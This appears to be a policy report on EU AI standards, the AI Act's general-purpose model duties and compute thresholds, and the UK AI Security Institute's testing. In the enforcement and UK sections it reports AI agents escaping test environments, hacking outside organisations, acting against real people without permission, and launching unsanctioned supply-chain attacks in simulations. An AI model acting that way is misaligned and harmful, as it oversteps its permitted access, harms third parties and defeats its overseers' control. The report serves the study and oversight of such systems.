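Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the legal effect of EN 18286 to 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision. Companies that follow the standard are presumed to comply with Article 17, a narrower effect than CEN-CENELEC suggested in July when it announced that the standard "changes everything". The standard covers the provider's procedures, so following it creates no presumption that the AI system is accurate or fair. Companies will have no presumption of conformity with the requirements that apply to the system itself until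 the Commission cites more standards.

### Private bodies and public law

CEN and CENELEC are private associations, but the standards they write can determine what a law requires in practice. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, thinks this arrangement lacks democratic control. In late 2024, it asked the European Commission about the Commission's role. The Commission replied that it was "not responsible for the content they produce", although it could decide whether to endorse a finished standard (European Commission, 2025).

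That answer appeared to conflict with *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. In the original Irish dispute, a builder claimed that stone used under a Dublin youth centre, where the floors and walls had cracked, did not meet a harmonised standard. The Court held that a cited harmonised standard forms part of EU law, so the Court can interpret it, and pointed to the Commission's duty to monitor how standards bodies write these standards. After Corporate Europe Observatory complained in July 2025, the Ombudsman, Anjinho (2025), opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to reconcile its answer with the ruling.

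In its reply, the Commission accepted that it had a "central role" before, during and after the drafting, but argued that it could not rewrite the technical content of a standard that followed the proper procedure and matched the law. The system does have other safeguards. Elected legislators set the requirements, companies may prove compliance in other ways, and the Commission can refuse a bad standard. These safeguards work better for lifts than for hiring software, because engineers can measure the load at which a cable breaks, while the choice of an acceptable error gap between older and younger applicants is partly political. If JTC 21 makes that choice in a technical clause, the legislators may never notice that they delegated it.

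### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory argues that large technology companies dominate JTC 21. The Commission has no official figures of its own, but cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the committee's experts. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

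The questionnaire is therefore weak evidence for either side. An "independent" expert may be a consultant to a technology company, which is why the complainant wanted consultants to name their clients. The number of experts is also a poor guide to who has time to write drafts. To provide some balance, the EU gives about €4.2 million a year on average to four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions, for their work on all kinds of standards. One of the four, Small Business Standards, leads the working group responsible for risk management and quality management.

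The complainant wanted JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude AI companies and the expertise that standards need. This is a good argument against banning members with conflicts of interest but a weak one against requiring disclosure, because an engineer from a company that makes hiring software could stay on the committee with their employer listed next to their name.

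### Paywalls and closed meetings

Standards bodies fund themselves partly by selling standards. DIN (2026), the German member of CEN, priced the draft of EN 18286 from €149.80. That is a small cost for a company about to launch a product, but more of an obstacle for a rejected job applicant who wants to know what the maker of the hiring software had to check. The full set of standards for the AI Act will contain many such documents. National bodies often let people read drafts for free while inviting comments, which helps people who learn of a draft during that period.

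Two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know* (March 2024), the Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them because they formed part of EU law. The Commission must therefore give people access to cited standards on request, although the ruling does not stop standards bodies from selling copies.

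The Commission argues that the ruling does not cover drafts, agendas and minutes because they have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The letter published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also extends to drafting papers. The practical case for releasing them is that the experts make the important choices before a standard becomes law, and someone who can read only the final text cannot see which alternatives they rejected or who opposed them.

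The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises the decision, which closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. Anjinho accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviewed the substance of their work before approving it. But she encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and two days later the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) publicised the request. The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to act. The Commission, however, has some power to insist on published membership lists, because it writes the standardisation requests and helps to pay for the system.

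### Speed against consensus

The delay in producing the standards may lower their quality, as the accelerated procedure of October 2025 shows. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if a draft passes its enquiry and skips the final vote, JTC 21 will deal with the comments in the next version. If a consumer group finds a serious gap during the enquiry, the Commission may therefore cite the standard with the gap still in it. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary, and the enquiry stays open to everyone. The Commission can refuse to cite a weak standard, but it will be under pressure to accept one as the legal deadline approaches.

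Raposo criticises the postponement on different grounds, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that extra time leaves those demands unchanged. Late standards do not prove her right, because the Commission faulted the drafts in its 2025 review, not the law. But some of the difficulty probably comes from the law, which requires engineers to turn fundamental rights into reproducible tests for dozens of unrelated uses.

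EN 18286 took nearly a year from the start of its enquiry to citation. A draft that entered enquiry in early December 2026 and moved at the same pace would gain legal effect in late November 2027, a few days before the Annex III duties begin. Providers would have to build their systems before they knew the final text.

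## The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act regulates high-risk systems according to their use, but a general-purpose model has no single use. A separate chapter of the Act therefore places duties on the company that makes the model, whatever its customers do with it. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the amendment that delayed the high-risk rules left them in force.

### Duties for all models and extra duties for a few

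The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, a model is normally considered general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Providers of such models must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Free open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024).

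Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the Act's definition of systemic risk, which is a risk specific to the most capable models. The risk must be able to significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, rights or society, and to spread at scale through products built on the models. Providers of these models must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft and attack. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, or red-teaming.

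A model counts as having systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* explains that the Commission can also designate a model below that figure, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The Commission weighs criteria such as the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can operate.

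### What a signatory does before release

The Act requires providers to evaluate models but does not explain how. The Commission asked independent experts to fill the gap with a voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the few companies whose models pose systemic risk need the safety chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted. A signatory has to take these steps:

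1. Write a safety framework that divides each risk into tiers, based on what a model can do, and states which safeguards each tier requires.
2. Identify the model's risks. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people.
3. Test the model for these risks and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
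4. Compare the results with the tiers, allowing a margin for error, and hold the model back if the risk is unacceptable.
5. Protect the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, against outside thieves and disloyal staff.
6. Send the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, a report on the model by its release. In some cases an interim report is enough at first, with the full one due within 15 working days.

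The company must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or nobody qualified is available.

The Code lets developers set their own risk limits, as NIST's framework does. Suppose a company's framework sets a tier at doubling a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task. In a trial with a harmless substitute, 3 of 20 novices succeed without the model and 9 of 20 succeed with it. Because the success rate has tripled, the company must add that tier's safeguards and check that they work before releasing the model. If it had set the tier at a fourfold increase, the same result would have required nothing more. But signatories have promised not to release a model that fails their own criteria, and the AI Office can see the report and challenge those criteria.

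### Who signed, and what a signature is worth

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that had signed the whole Code by September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the list.

The Commission presents the Code as comparable to a harmonised standard, but the two differ in law.

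| | Harmonised standard | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | CEN and CENELEC | Independent experts appointed by the Commission |
| Official approval | Citation in the Official Journal | Assessment by the Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states |
| Legal effect | Presumption of conformity | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance |

If a company has a presumption of conformity, a regulator needs evidence against the company. Signing a code of practice gives a company only a recognised way to make its own case, which the Commission can still find weak. Article 55, quoted in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, lets providers rely on a code "until a harmonised standard is published". That may take a long time, because the Commission had not requested one by October 2026, as the European Parliament noted. Until a standard is published, the maker of even the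 most powerful model cannot gain a presumption of conformity, although a maker of hiring software can gain one for its quality management.

A company that refuses to sign the code of practice must still meet all its legal duties. It has to show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Signing mainly saves a company from having to design and defend its own method of compliance.

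### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train a model. For a typical language model, a good approximation is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model reads a token and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust that parameter. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

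The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations. The revoked Executive Order 14110 used 10²⁶, and California's SB 53 now uses the same figure. A cluster of 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would reach the EU threshold in about 29 days and the 10²⁶ threshold in about 290. The table applies all three rules to hypothetical models.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | AI Act | Executive Order 14110 | SB 53 |
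|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 100 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ | Basic duties only | No report | Not a frontier model |
| Birch | 200 billion | 20 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | Presumed systemic risk | No report | Not a frontier model |
| Cedar | 1 trillion | 30 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | Presumed systemic risk | Report to the government | Frontier model |

Later training can push a model over the compute threshold. Suppose a company uses 8.5 × 10²⁵ operations for a model's initial training and another 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁶, so the model falls under SB 53. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) points out that SB 53 counts retraining. The executive order did not specify whether later stages counted.

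In the EU, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. For Birch, that threshold is 8 × 10²⁴ operations. A bank that uses 10²³ operations to adapt Birch to its own documents remains a customer.

Crossing the thresholds also has different consequences. Birch's developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, but it can use evidence of the model's capabilities to argue that the presumption is wrong (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission could also designate Alder if it proved unusually capable. SB 53 has no procedure for a developer to contest its model's status or for a regulator to designate a model.

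### Is compute still a test of danger?

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. backslashN called this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computers. A reply pointed out that Kaplan had written "most", so the strongest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

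Even so, models that advance the frontier can fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model. Under the EU AI Act's recitals, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk (wording as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute). SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ fails that test if it misses such models. The EU's lower threshold is less likely to miss them, because a developer would have to use less than a tenth of the compute in SB 53's threshold to stay below it.

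That margin may not last. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put different tests on one scale to compare models over time and estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about 15 months. Compute used after training matters too. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that agents can solve harder tasks when evaluators let them use more compute during the test. That extra compute does not count towards a training threshold.

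A fixed threshold also covers more models as hardware gets cheaper, including many that are no longer near the frontier. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Raising the threshold would reduce that number, but it would also exclude more of the efficient models that Kaplan described.

Compute still has practical advantages. A developer knows how much a model will use before training ends, whereas nobody can measure the model's capabilities until it exists. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argued for using it as a first filter that is updated regularly and combined with other measures. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed one such measure, pretraining loss, which records how well a model predicts text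 after its first stage of training. Kaplan shared Anthropic's figures but warned that loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Compute is therefore a reasonable basis for deciding which developers must show their test results, but a poor one for concluding that a model below the threshold is safe. The AI Act is better suited to this use of compute than SB 53 because the Commission can designate models below the threshold, provided it finds out about them in time.

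### What the AI Office can do

The duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and fine companies. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, put the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and one with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover.

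The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for evaluating models and acting on breaches. Evaluators may ask for the model's weights, its source code and every level of access the company gives its own staff. They can have the company switch off logs that would record what they test. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach. It must give the company at least 21 days to answer its findings before imposing a fine. The Commission's powers go well beyond the voluntary access American developers give CAISI.

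The office has few people to use its powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The office can hire outside experts, but the Commission has to check their independence, including whether they had contracts with AI companies in the previous 12 months. Many evaluators work for the developers they test, so this check may exclude some of the best.

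### The first investigations

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright.

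Two incidents during the summer made these questions urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating both companies (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The Commission has not announced a fine.

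Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. An agent that escapes during testing may fall under this exclusion. However, Article 55 requires providers to reduce systemic risks that may arise from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. This wording would have little purpose if the duties began only at release. The argument for coverage is more persuasive when the escaped model is a version of one already on sale than when the company never meant to sell it. If the exclusion applies, the strictest law on frontier models will not cover testing before release, when a developer knows least about what its model can do.

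### Companies outside the EU

The Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps the documentation and deals with the authorities. Selling access over the internet counts as placing a model on the market, so the Act covers online models even though it is unclear whether they are "products" under trade law.

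A developer can avoid the duties by keeping its model out of the EU. If the developer clearly excludes the EU and a European company builds the model into a product anyway, the Commission's guidelines treat the European company as the model's provider. That company would have to document a model it did not train. Enforcement is harder against a foreign company with no European office or revenue. The Commission can order such a company to withdraw a model, but cannot delete copies of open weights that people have already downloaded.

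### Do EU rules become global rules?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread abroad because the European market is so large. Companies may follow the rules everywhere because making separate versions of a product costs too much, and other governments may copy the law. Safety testing spreads easily in the first way, since a developer that tests a model for help with biological weapons to satisfy the AI Office has also tested the model it sells in Brazil. But the developer can still block European users or release the model to them later.

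The best evidence for the effect is that most leading American developers signed the Code, even though the US mission to the EU had objected to it in April 2025. However, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published safety frameworks with capability tiers before the Code existed, and its drafters based the European rules on that practice. The EU's own contribution was to require the companies to show their full reports to a regulator.

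Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The refusal is weaker evidence against the effect than it seems, because Meta stayed in the European market, where the Act still binds it.

Delayed releases show that companies can treat Europe separately. OpenAI brought its video generator Sora to the EU in February 2025, almost three months after its American launch, and ChatGPT agent was also delayed in Europe that summer. Meta's licence for Llama 4, from April 2025, withheld rights to the model from companies and individuals based in the EU. All these products appeared before the duties on general-purpose models began, so the AI Act can explain the delays only in part, if at all. Data protection law is a more likely cause in Meta's case, since an Irish regulator's objections had already held up its AI assistant. But the delays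 weaken the assumption that Europe is too valuable a market for companies to postpone releases there.

Other governments have copied parts of the EU's rules. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, also has stricter rules for sensitive uses and for models above a compute threshold, but the government set that threshold at the American figure of 10²⁶ operations.

The United States has used trade threats to put pressure on the EU over its rules. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies, and in December his trade representative named European firms, including Mistral, that could face restrictions in retaliation. The EU delayed its rules for high-risk systems the following year, though delays to the technical standards were reason enough to do so. It did not delay enforcement against developers of general-purpose models, the largest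 of which are mostly American. So far, however, the Commission has only asked those companies for information. It is unclear whether it would impose a large fine or a ban, since either could provoke American retaliation and a ban would also cut European customers off from a model they use.

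## The UK approach to frontier AI: government testing without a general AI law

The EU's AI Office can order a developer to let it evaluate a model, while the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) needs the developer's agreement. The British approach combines UK AISI's testing with a short list of principles that existing regulators apply in their own fields.

### Five principles for existing regulators

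Rishi Sunak's government set out its AI principles in a March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It decided not to create a new regulator, arguing that AI's risks depend on how it is used and that each field's regulator knows those uses best. The principles have no legal force, so a regulator that wants to enforce one has to find a suitable power in existing law, which is fairly easy for software that ranks job applicants.

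| Principle | What it means for hiring software | Existing law that can help |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | The software works reliably and resists tampering | Data protection law |
| Appropriate transparency and explainability | Applicants can find out that software ranked them, and roughly how | Data protection law |
| Fairness | The software does not discriminate unlawfully | Equality Act 2010 |
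| Accountability and governance | Somebody identifiable answers for the results | Data protection law |
| Contestability and redress | A rejected applicant can challenge the decision | Data protection law and employment tribunals |

In November 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, published the results of its audits of companies that supply AI recruitment tools. Some tools let recruiters filter out applicants with legally protected characteristics, and others guessed people's gender and ethnicity from their names. The office made almost 300 recommendations. It did this under data protection law, without an AI law, three years before the EU's new duties for hiring software begin. But data protection authorities in the EU have similar powers, so job applicants there will eventually have both kinds of protection.

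The approach works less well for frontier models. The Information Commissioner can ask how a developer used personal data, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, can deal with some illegal content from chatbots. But no British regulator is responsible for deciding whether a developer may release a model that can break into a hospital's network. Sunak's government responded to that gap by testing models.

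### Bletchley, Seoul and a new name

Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that frontier AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. A smaller group of governments, without China, also agreed with leading developers that governments should help test models before and after release. Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute at the summit, building on a taskforce he had created earlier that year.

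The agreement did not specify how much access a developer had to give, or when. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not let the institute test their models before release.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made more specific promises. Each would publish a safety framework and define the level of risk it considered intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risks below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model. Four more companies joined later. The companies set their own limits, and no government could enforce them. They had promised to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025, but by March only 12 companies had done so, according to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

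On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The new name suited the new administration in Washington, but the institute had tested whether models could help with cyberattacks and weapons from the start. The main work it lost was on bias, which passed to the regulators in each field. It still does what most people would call safety research, studying whether models do things nobody asked them to do.

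### How the institute tests a model

UK AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, negotiates access with each developer. CyberScoop reported that companies had given UK AISI and its American counterpart their models, training data and classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Testers can switch a classifier off to measure the model's own abilities, or leave it on to see how hard it is to bypass.

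The AI Security Institute has evaluated frontier AI systems since November 2023 in areas that matter to national security and public safety. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the first public summary of the results, found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. By July 2026 the institute was also publishing research on models that cheat in tests and on the monitors developers use to watch AI inside their own companies.

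Some tests measure what a model tends to do. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the AI Security Institute gave it cybersecurity exercises and watched for attacks outside the exercise. Other language models simulated the whole scenario, so no real computer was at risk. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model made such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people later install.

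Tests with real internet access are riskier. On 28 July 2026, the AI Security Institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. The institute's *Incident Report* describes how AI agents in the test had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. The institute deliberately tests under permissive conditions, with some safety filters off, and in July it could not fully contain the agents. A government that wants access to models without their usual safeguards therefore needs to be able to contain them.

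The institute puts its budget at £66 million, which roughly fits the $80 million or so a year implied by ABC News's comparison with CAISI in November. It has reported more than 100 technical staff, considerably more people than the evaluation unit of the EU's AI Office has, but its legal powers are weaker than the Office's.

### Zero Energy

The institute's hardest published test of hacking ability is Zero Energy, a cyber range, or simulated computer network, that represents a well-defended company. The designers left a weak path for models to find in earlier ranges, but planted none in this one. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range. The institute worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the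 design.

The institute tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. It had access to a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The gap between no successes and twelve is far too large to be luck, though twelve successes in a row do not prove that a model never fails. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve runs. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the best result the institute had reported in April was Claude Mythos Preview's success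 against a small, weakly defended network.

An ordinary customer might not be able to repeat the attack. The abstract of the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results do not show how the models perform with safeguards on. The results are most relevant to what someone could do after stealing the model or defeating its safeguards.

The test also became outdated quickly. Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, wrote that he had expected the range to last much longer. Once the best models solve it every time, evaluators can use it to compare how dangerous they are only by the speed and cost of their solutions. A standards committee that had adopted Zero Energy as its test of hacking ability would already need to replace it.

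The institute published the results on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra. The results supported OpenAI's decision to rate the model "Critical" in the company's framework for cyber risk. The National Cyber Security Centre used them to urge organisations to review their defences. If the institute had thought the model too dangerous to release, it could have told OpenAI and ministers, but OpenAI could legally have released it anyway. The institute cannot require a company to provide a model, fix it or withhold it from release.

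### BSI, the AI Standards Hub and a piece of software

Most of Britain's formal standards work takes place outside the institute. BSI sends British experts to the ISO/IEC and European committees on AI and also writes its own standards. One of these, BS 30440 from 2023, sets out how to check healthcare AI products, including whether there is evidence that they work and fit safely into clinical practice. A hospital can ask a supplier to meet the standard even though no AI law requires this.

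The AI Standards Hub, which opened in October 2022, helps people find AI standards and influence their content. The Alan Turing Institute, BSI and the National Physical Laboratory run it with government support. It keeps a searchable database of standards and offers training, which is useful to small companies and charities that cannot send an engineer to every standards meeting.

For frontier models, UK AISI's software may have had more influence than ISO or IEC. In May 2024 the institute released Inspect, a free program for building and running AI evaluations, and testers in other countries and companies have adopted it. Laboratories that write their tests in Inspect can run exactly the same test as each other, with the same number of attempts and the same scoring. This gives them some of the benefits of a measurement standard without a three-year wait. But one government's institute controls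 this common tool, without the voting or appeals that ISO and IEC require.

### The American request of September 2026

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and gave it only to approved American organisations. UK AISI did not receive it. Jones reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026) that Anthropic had not bypassed the institute before. The company did not explain why it withheld the model, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026).

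A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

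It is unclear when the White House made the request. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) dates it to September and treats it as the cause of Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.1. That can be right only if the White House asked by 1 September, the day Mythos 5.1 launched. UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released two days later, so either the request did not cover that model or American testers had already finished with it.

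A senior administration official gave Politico two reasons: the government wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners, and it was entitled to go first "because they're American companies". The first reason has some force. A model that can find unknown weaknesses in software is a danger to the US government's networks, and each additional organisation that holds an unguarded copy is another place someone could steal it from. The July incident at UK AISI would have been a further reason for caution, although the official did not mention it.

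Securing American systems first, however, justifies only a short delay. UK AISI had helped to test Fable 5 before its release in June, so American and British testing could both take place before the same launch. The request also went further than Trump's executive order of June, which did not specify which foreign governments had to wait.

The clearest effect was on Mythos 5.1, which went into use without British testing. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), the request may also have affected three models released on 22 September: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. UK AISI can test a model after release, as any customer could, but it must then test with the safeguards in place, and any warning comes after the public has the model.

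The White House dropped the request within weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again share unreleased models with UK AISI, after private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Neither Trump's representatives nor the companies immediately commented, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The institute had access to GPT-6.2 Astra for four days in November, which is better evidence than the Telegraph's report that access had resumed, at least for OpenAI.

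Companies had voluntarily given UK AISI access for years, so the arrangement had some value. But it depended on the consent of the US government as well as the developers. The White House interrupted it without changing a law or breaking a treaty, and could do so again. Developers also had good reason not to treat a US government request as optional, because the Commerce Department had shown in June that it was willing to impose export controls on a model.

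The AI Security Institute can still learn something by testing open-weight models, which anyone can download without permission. After testing the Chinese model GLM-5.2, the institute reported that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months in cyber capability. If American developers withheld all access to their models, the institute could still measure roughly the same level of hacking ability within the year, but by then attackers could also have downloaded models with that ability.

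### The promised bill

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which listed the new government's planned laws, said only that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". In November Kyle said that a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give the institute more independence from ministers.

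The bill did not appear. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed it partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a private member's bill, drafted by ControlAI, that would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and require the government to restrict its possible precursors. Private members' bills rarely pass without government support. A parliamentary committee also called for a dedicated AI bill that month.

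Ministers' statements have since been tougher than their plans. Butcher reported that Narayan was preparing to warn on 12 October that frontier developers could not be left to regulate themselves. Narayan planned to announce an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill with stricter rules on reporting AI-related security breaches. The amendment would apply to operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, so it would not require OpenAI or Anthropic to submit a model for testing.

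Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN in September that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue common safety standards, a plan that became the proposed "Manchester Compact". Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

### Should Britain legislate?

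One argument for a law is that voluntary testing covers only the developers that agree to it, and a careless developer has the most reason to refuse. A careful developer may also hesitate if testing would delay its launch while a rival skips it. A legal duty would apply to both. It could also require developers to wait for the results before releasing a model, or let a minister delay a release if the results are alarming. The institute has no such power under the current voluntary arrangement.

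However, a law could damage the government's relationship with AI companies, which has given it unusually deep access. Companies have shared training data and versions of their models without safeguards, but under a legal duty they might send only what the law required, after legal review. This risk is real, but it depends on how the law is drafted. EU law already lets evaluators request very deep access, so a UK law could at least formally require the same.

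The reach of British law is also doubtful. A duty to test models before sale in Britain would probably have covered Claude Opus 5.5 but not Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic did not offer there. If the US government banned the export of a model, a developer could not obey both governments and would presumably obey the American one. Developers could also launch late in Britain or not at all. Britain has more influence over Google DeepMind, which is based in London, although its owner is American.

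Burnham's preference for international principles makes sense for limits on what a model may do. If Britain chose its own limits now and the G20 agreed on others, companies would face another set of rules. But given Trump's opposition to robust regulation, an agreement with American support may take years or contain very little. Parliament could leave those limits for later and require developers now to notify UK AISI before they release a frontier model in Britain and to let it run tests. A developer could then no longer decline testing simply because the White House had asked it to, though the law would not protect the institute from another American ban.

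## Joint testing by government institutes

In a joint evaluation, institutes from two or more countries plan a test together, run it on the same AI model and compare their findings. The results provide evidence about both the model and the test. A joint evaluation does not create a standard, because no standards body has approved the method and nobody has to use it again. It also differs from mutual recognition, under which one country accepts another's test result in place of its own. For example, even if British and Japanese testers get the same score in a joint evaluation, Britain can still insist on running the next test itself.

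### The International Network

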